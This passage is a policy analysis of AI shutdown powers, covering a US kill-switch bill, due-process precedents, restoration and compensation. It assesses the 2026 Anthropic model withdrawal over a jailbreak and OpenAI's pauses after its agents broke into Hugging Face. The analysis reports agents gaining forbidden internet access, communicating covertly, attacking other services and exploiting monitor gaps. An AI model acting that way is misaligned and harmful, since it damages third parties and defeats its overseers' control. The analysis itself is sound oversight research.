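The penalties may also come too late and be too small to deter a large company. The Secretary may fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that just meets the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $100 million a day would lose a fifth of its daily revenue and might prefer to pay. The EU avoids this problem by linking fines to turnover.

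### When review may follow action

The bill lets the government act before it hears from the company. Whether the US Constitution allows this depends mainly on the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. The test weighs the person's possible loss, and the risk of a mistake that further safeguards would avoid, against the burden those safeguards would place on the government and the public. Alexander and Simon adapt this test for AI persons.

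The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that welfare recipients must have a hearing before the government stops their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on. It later decided that George Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. Those benefits did not depend on financial need, the decision to stop them rested mostly on medical records that a hearing would do little to clarify, and he would receive back payments if he won. But money paid later does not always repair a temporary loss. The dissenting opinion noted that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure in the meantime, and that his family had to sleep in one bed after creditors took their furniture.

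A company whose AI model is suspended usually stands to lose some days of revenue. The risk of suspending a model by mistake may be high, as the earlier figures for false alarms suggest. But a telephone call to the company's engineers might catch most obvious mistakes within an hour, while a full hearing could take weeks. When an agent is already attacking a hospital, there is no time for either. If officials are worried about an unreleased model and its developer agrees to hold it back, they can arrange a full hearing before giving any order.

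Officials who act first must then hear the other side quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend a racehorse trainer without a prior hearing after his horse failed a drug test. It still ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, so he might have served the whole suspension before he got one. An AI company could likewise serve a two-week suspension and not win in court until three months later.

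A coal mining law is the best precedent for the House bill. It lets federal inspectors close a mine immediately if it poses an imminent danger, and the government must answer a request for temporary relief from the closure within five days. The Supreme Court upheld that procedure in 1981. A closure order also expires after 30 days unless the government has held a public hearing near the mine. The House bill allows equally fast action but lacks this protection, and adding it would make the bill fairer and easier to defend in court.

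Customers would have less protection than the company. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. By that reasoning, a hospital that depends on a suspended model would have no constitutional right to a hearing either. The House bill gives only the company a right to petition. Congress could let operators of essential services ask for an exemption. Their requests would also give the Secretary information the developer may not have.

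### Other proposals, and where they stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted no shutdown power by early December. Broadband Breakfast reports that Congressman Ted Lieu wanted it to pass his bill before the new Congress took office in January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety legislation, but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president would still have to sign it.

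Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced models to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, under a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy's approach avoids giving politicians a new power they could misuse, but it is the weakest safeguard against a developer that knows about a danger and keeps its model running for the money.

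California's governor ordered work on a kill switch on 18 September, and recommendations followed two months later. They would let the state shut down a model before a court reviews the decision, though this power would still require legislation. As with the House bill, how well the plan protects a company depends on how soon a judge hears the case. A hearing within a few days would protect the company much better than a right to sue.

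In the UK, a proposed amendment would have allowed the government to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The title quotes a common objection, that a British switch would do nothing about systems in the United States. This is mostly true, but the switch could still shut down copies that run in Britain, including those of foreign companies. It would cause more disruption than an order against one model, because a data centre's other customers would lose service too.

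| Law or proposal | Who could order a stop | Target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A company's model | Not enacted |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Its own model | Not enacted after the failed attempt in September |
| California's plan | State officials | A company's model | Recommendation only |
| UK amendment | The government | Data centres | The government rejected calls for a kill switch |
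| EU AI Act | The Commission and national authorities | A model's or system's availability | Law, with duties taking effect in stages |

### False assurance and a new point of attack

Some critics think a shutdown law would make people feel safer without protecting them. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal requirement and do nothing more. Lieu compares his bill to crash testing for cars, and carmakers do compete for higher safety ratings as well as passing the legal tests. But car buyers can look up those ratings, and they have no comparable way to judge how well a company can stop its model. Thierer's objection would be weaker if the department published the results of shutdown drills.

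Some intrusions last long enough for an order to stop the model to be useful even after it has acted. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. SC Media's *A 'kill switch' law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* argues that an order comes too late because the model has already acted, and that the real failure in the 2026 incidents was that agents could reach systems that should have been closed to them. Better access control would indeed prevent more harm than any order.

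A stop order may also go to the wrong company. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the small program that runs an agent can switch to another developer's model if it loses access to the first. The House bill would let the Secretary order only "the covered entity at issue" to act, so an order to the second developer might need a separate finding that its model was involved in an incident. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee success. Guaranteed success is too demanding a standard, since an order that forces an agent onto a weaker model may give defenders enough time to secure their systems. Perez proposes emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure, which would let officials act against the program's own server.

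The same authority would help in the scenario that opens the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), where a rogue system changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks air traffic control. An order to the developer would achieve nothing because its staff could not log in, but a cloud firm or data centre operator might still be able to cut the system off.

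A criminal who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could disable a model that hospitals use, or threaten to do so for a ransom. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill would give the government neither direct access to developers' servers nor a universal switch, so hackers could not seize a single control that shuts down every model. They could still break into one developer's mechanism or forge a shutdown order. Companies could guard against forgery by calling the department back on a number they already have, and against break-ins by requiring two employees to approve any shutdown that affects all users. Requiring two approvals would slow a genuine emergency stop, so the rule should not apply when an engineer halts a single agent.

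Supporters reply that companies need a reliable way to stop their systems in any case. In endorsements published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter points out that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down, and another predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who cannot. If so, companies will build the mechanisms for their own benefit, and the law would matter mainly when a company has no such mechanism or refuses to use one that works.

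### Political misuse and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Thierer also thinks the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. The best recent evidence for his fear is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the limits the company set on military use of its models. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement law that officials had previously used only against foreign adversaries such as the Chinese company Huawei. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment.

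The ruling shows that the fear of misuse is realistic, since officials were apparently willing to use a security power against an American company that had displeased them. It also shows that a court can object, although the judge found only that the action was likely unlawful, which is not a final judgment. A blacklisted company loses government business but can keep serving everyone else while it sues, whereas a shutdown order under the House bill would take effect at once and stay in force during the petition. An official could therefore do most of the damage before any judge ruled.

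The bill defines loss of control so broadly that an official could easily find a pretext for an order. Every large developer has agents that sometimes pursue unintended goals in small ways, so an official who wanted to hurt one company could cite an incident at that company and ignore the same conduct elsewhere. The order would have to be proportionate, but a court might take weeks to enforce that limit.

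Supporters can answer that officials already have such power and use it without clear rules. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's article on the June export controls, describes enormous federal power over frontier AI with no coherent framework for using it. A statute could restrain officials by requiring a defined incident and a proportionate response, but only if it replaces the improvised powers. The House bill leaves them in place, so an official who could not meet its conditions could still use export controls.

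Congress could reduce the danger by making the statute the only way to order a domestic shutdown on AI safety grounds. It could also require the Secretary to publish reasons within a few days, to explain why similar conduct by other companies did not lead to an order, and to get a judge's approval for any suspension longer than a week. The Secretary could put details that would help attackers in a secret annex. An inspector general should examine refusals to act as well as orders, since protecting a favoured company is also an abuse.

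### When the system may return

The House bill does not say when an order ends or what a company must do to have it lifted. Perez finds the same gap in nearly all existing rules on stopping AI. When Anthropic's models returned in stages after the June order, the company and officials had to settle the conditions without a statute to guide them.

Aviation has the most developed practice. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents. They let the aircraft fly again that spring once airlines had made approved changes to the battery system, although American investigators did not publish their report on the cause until late 2014. The new design enclosed the battery in a steel box that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. This gave regulators good reason to think another battery failure would not endanger the aircraft, so they did not need to know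 exactly why the batteries had failed.

An AI overseer should accept the same kind of evidence. Developers may never find out why a model concealed something, so requiring a full explanation could keep a useful system out of service forever. They could instead show that the failure no longer occurs in tests they did not design, that the agent can no longer reach the systems it attacked, and that the stop mechanism works in a drill. The tests alone would not be enough, because a model might have learned only to behave well in them. Limits on what the agent can reach still protect people even if the model has not changed.

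Restarting the system in stages reduces the harm if the decision to restart was a mistake. The developer might first run the model on isolated machines, then open it to a few customers who have a fallback, and then to everyone. Each stage needs a minimum length, a list of findings that would send the model back a stage, and someone outside the company to check the results. Essential services that suffer most from the outage have a good claim to early access, but a failed repair would also do the most harm there. They should come first only if their staff can take over from the model immediately.

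Orders should also have time limits, because the harm from a stop can outlast the stop itself. After the US government halted deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An open-ended order makes this worse because customers and employees cannot tell whether to wait. An order based on suspicion could expire after 14 days unless the regulator persuaded a judge to extend it. Once the regulator has proved a serious fault, the suspension could continue, with a review every month or so, until the developer shows that it has fixed the fault. The developer should bear that burden because, if the suspension expired automatically, a dangerous model could return to service when an official missed a deadline.

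Compensation is the hardest part to design. American law rarely requires the government to pay when it stops something dangerous. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down private cedar trees without paying for their value, to protect nearby apple orchards from a disease the trees carried. Legislators can be more generous, and have reason to be, because if most suspended models turn out to be harmless, their developers will have borne a large cost for everyone else's safety. The money should come from a fund that all large developers pay into, because a regulator that had to pay for each mistake out of its own budget would hesitate to act.

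The fund should pay essential services first, because they neither created the risk nor profited from the model. A developer should receive nothing if its negligence caused the incident, and less if it delayed reporting. In bird flu outbreaks, the US Department of Agriculture similarly pays farmers for poultry it orders them to kill, but not for birds the disease has already killed, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early loses less money than one who hides it.

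## Two interventions of 2026 judged by these tests

Overseers stopped some of the world's most capable AI systems twice in the summer of 2026. In June the US government, acting on disputed evidence, made Anthropic withdraw two models because it feared people would misuse them. In July OpenAI began to shut down its own research runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This second intervention was mainly self-restraint, and by then nobody disputed that the agents had acted without authorisation.

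### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline and came back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

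Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or remove the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and both models were offline by ten.

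Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to the models, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not forbid Americans to use them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to those models and kept its others available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. That is plausible, since they had asked the company to remove the model only hours earlier.

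The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Some outlets had reported that Fable came back in mid-June with nationality checks. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) retracted that claim because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

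### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, wrote that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Transformer, an unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

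The jailbreak concerned Fable, so it does not explain why the order also covered Mythos. A dispute over Mythos's users may explain that. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had approved 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

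Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic added that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all releases in the industry.

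Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of 30 June, says that Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail the first statement left out. But every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of safeguards that his order treated as inadequate. But Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

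These tests address the complaint about the particular jailbreak, but they do not rule out that someone could have widened it. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) reports a claim that a British government team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. If true, that would have been a much better reason for an order, but the claim is second-hand, and the same article repeats the false story about Fable's return in mid-June. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

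### How much notice Anthropic received

The two sides seem to contradict each other about whether the government gave Anthropic notice of its concerns. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable's export a security threat. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the jailbreak, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

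These accounts are mostly compatible. Officials asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to, and Anthropic had already learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. But the only request with a published date came on 12 June, the day of the order, so Anthropic had at most a few hours' notice that the government might force the models offline. Ninety minutes is long enough to switch off a model but not to repair and test its safeguards, so the offer to let Anthropic fix the problem gave it little real chance to do so.

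One official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models. This might refer to an earlier request. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether they had shared the facts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether there was an earlier warning unless someone publishes dated messages.

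### Whether the order was legal

The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a general rule. Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on military intelligence and a statute on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation concerns users from specified countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. It also questions whether answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

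Rozenshtein made the best case for the government. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes some of a model's output, such as instructions for a cyberattack. The rules even more clearly cover the model's weights, so the department could probably keep those from Anthropic's foreign engineers. But he thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

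Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. As the Harvard essay points out, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs, which weakens the argument from dangerous output. The power to send such letters exists, but this letter went well beyond the power's established uses.

No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian employees, sued on 23 June, claiming that losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). This claim is hard to believe because Fable had been on sale for three days and Legion's competitors lost it too. Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the government can use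 the same legal argument again.

### Whether the order was justified

The government alleged that there was a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, which is the kind of cause that can justify intervention. A specific report from a credible tester was enough evidence for urgent checks, and perhaps a brief limit on the affected function, but not for withdrawing both models worldwide. If weaker models could find and exploit the same flaws, withdrawing Fable removed almost none of the risk from this jailbreak, however likely hackers were to use it. The government needed evidence that the jailbreak unlocked abilities other models lacked.

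It is still unclear whether the government had such evidence. In July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the technical details were unknown and that it was not known whether any third party had validated them. Officials may have had secret intelligence, but Anthropic never saw such evidence and so could not correct any mistakes in it.

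On the published facts, the order also fails the test of necessity, because officials had narrower options. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That case differs because limiting a new release takes nothing away from existing customers, but officials could still have asked Anthropic to restrict Fable to vetted customers. If their worry about Mythos was one suspicious partner, they could have had Anthropic remove that partner.

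The harm to most users was probably modest, because they had hardly had time to depend on Fable and could return to the model they had used the week before. Foreign governments had more to lose. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many American allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. It adds that a presidential memorandum earlier that month had insisted that no company should be able to disable AI on which American forces depend. The order left allied governments depending on AI that someone else could disable.

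Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the government's motive suspect. Rozenshtein writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that officials reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But Jassy's warning gave officials a separate reason to act, so this does not prove retaliation. Their case would have been stronger if they had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

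The models' return was handled better than their removal. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which was sensible because the government knew who would use it. To address the fault the government had complained about, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

However, the government published no conditions for lifting the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Anthropic also promised officials early access to its future models. Early access may be good policy, but it has little to do with repairing this jailbreak, and a company whose best product is offline is in a weak position to refuse. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing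 afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, though no statute requires the government to approve a model.

### A graduated response to the jailbreak

Rasser proposes a graduated set of responses that would have suited the June case. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and a model that gave attackers moderate help would have its access narrowed. A dangerous ability would justify temporary restrictions if users could bypass its safeguards, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. For credible, acute threats, an independent agency would review the claim within 72 hours. It could then order a temporary measure and would have to explain its decision in writing within 30 days.

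On 12 June officials could have given Anthropic the Amazon report and asked it to block Fable from analysing large codebases for the weekend. The limit would have had to be crude, because a prompt that gets past one classifier may get past another. Many programmers would have lost a useful function for a few days, but everyone else could have kept using the model.

Government testers could have spent those days trying to widen the jailbreak and running the same prompts on rival models. Seventy-two hours might be too short to rule out every variation, but it is long enough to find that Claude Haiku 4.5 can do what the jailbroken Fable did. If the testers had unlocked abilities that no other public model had, the next step would have been to limit Fable to vetted customers. A full withdrawal would have been reasonable if attackers were already using such a jailbreak and Anthropic could not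 block them.

### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

The July case involved an actual attack, so nobody needed to infer what a system might do. The attack began in a test of hacking skills, which OpenAI ran with weaker safeguards than its public products have. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

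Most of the dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices forbidden messages and internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
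| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and discloses its role |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a wider pause after another model gains limited internet access |
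| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that training has resumed |

After the alert, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running in any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume, and quarantined the research model's weights. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

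OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause both to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. CrowdStrike, a security firm, worked with OpenAI to check its account of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour independently and published their report on the same day as OpenAI's.

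The September pause was wider because it covered evaluation and internal use of the most capable models as well as training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind it to 2 September, but it probably happened on 20 September, the date given in news reports at the time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which also points to 20 September. By 23 October, when OpenAI issued its statement, the pause was over and the company had barred internet access during frontier training.

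### Whether OpenAI did enough

Hugging Face did not know who was running the agents, so it could only remove them from its own systems. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI might have found them sooner if there had been a reliable way to ask every large developer to check its logs.

By 20 July, OpenAI had more than enough cause and evidence to stop its own models, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. Its main failure was waiting so long. Pausing an internal test for a day takes nothing away from customers, so the unauthorised internet access in late May was already sufficient reason for a pause. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what its staff had seen in May.

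OpenAI also resumed testing too soon. It rebuilt the crashed service and restarted within days, before anyone understood that agents had been using the service to communicate. In Gruetzemacher's terms, engineers treated the outage as accidental and reset the system without ruling out an adversary.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it took targeted measures. It stopped the riskiest work first and let customers keep their products. Quarantining the research model's weights also preserved evidence. OpenAI bore most of the burden itself, including new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

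The measures may have been too mild. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another model gained internet access by exploiting a configuration error that the summer's repairs had left in place. This does not show that the restart was reckless, because OpenAI contained the incident and then paused more of its work than before.

Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and repaired the flaws they found. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort to exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions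 unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work that it could not make safe, and it cites the pause announced in August as an example of keeping that promise. But the company decides for itself when the promise applies and when it has done enough to continue. Its competitors were still training models, so it had a strong incentive to conclude that the repairs were adequate.

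A graduated response would have begun in May with a pause of the affected runs and a report to the head of security. After the July outage, OpenAI could have continued ordinary research but kept hacking tests suspended until someone explained the agents' activity. It could also have extended its existing monitors to those tests, which would have been a small burden compared with the later pauses. The July alert justified stopping every copy of the research model at once, since the fault could have been in their shared weights. The largest runs should then have restarted last, after an outside evaluator checked the repairs.

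### The verdicts compared

| Test | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's response to its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sufficient in kind, if the jailbreak unlocked unusual abilities | Clearly sufficient, because agents broke into other companies |
| Evidence | Enough for urgent checks, but not for a worldwide withdrawal on the public record | Conclusive by 20 July, and enough for a short pause in late May |
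| Necessity | Not shown, because officials had milder options | Met, since OpenAI stopped risky work and let other work continue |
| Proportionality | Doubtful, with modest harm to most users and more to allied governments | Little harm to outsiders from the pauses, but much more from the delay |
| Authority | Disputed, and no court ruled | Clear, because OpenAI owned the models |
| Restoration | Sensible stages, but no published conditions | Careful stages after July, but no independent approval |

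The public record is too incomplete to settle some of these verdicts. Amazon's full report could show that the jailbreak was more serious than Anthropic claims. That would strengthen the government's case on evidence, but it would not explain why officials skipped milder measures. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's October repairs work. They also cannot tell whether two weeks was long enough for the first pause, because OpenAI did not publish the standard its models had to meet before training resumed.

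The government imposed a harsher measure than OpenAI did, on weaker evidence. It took about a day to go from a disputed report to an order that removed two products worldwide, whereas OpenAI took almost eight weeks to stop its tests after first directly observing forbidden behaviour. Part of the reason is that officials lost no revenue when Fable went offline, while stopping in May would have delayed OpenAI's own research.

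A regulator that knew about the July attack would have had good grounds to order OpenAI to stop the agents, but by then OpenAI was already stopping them. Outside control over the restarts would have been more useful. If OpenAI had needed an independent evaluator's approval to resume hacking tests after the 4 July outage, someone would have had to ask, before the agents reached Hugging Face, why they were crashing the service.
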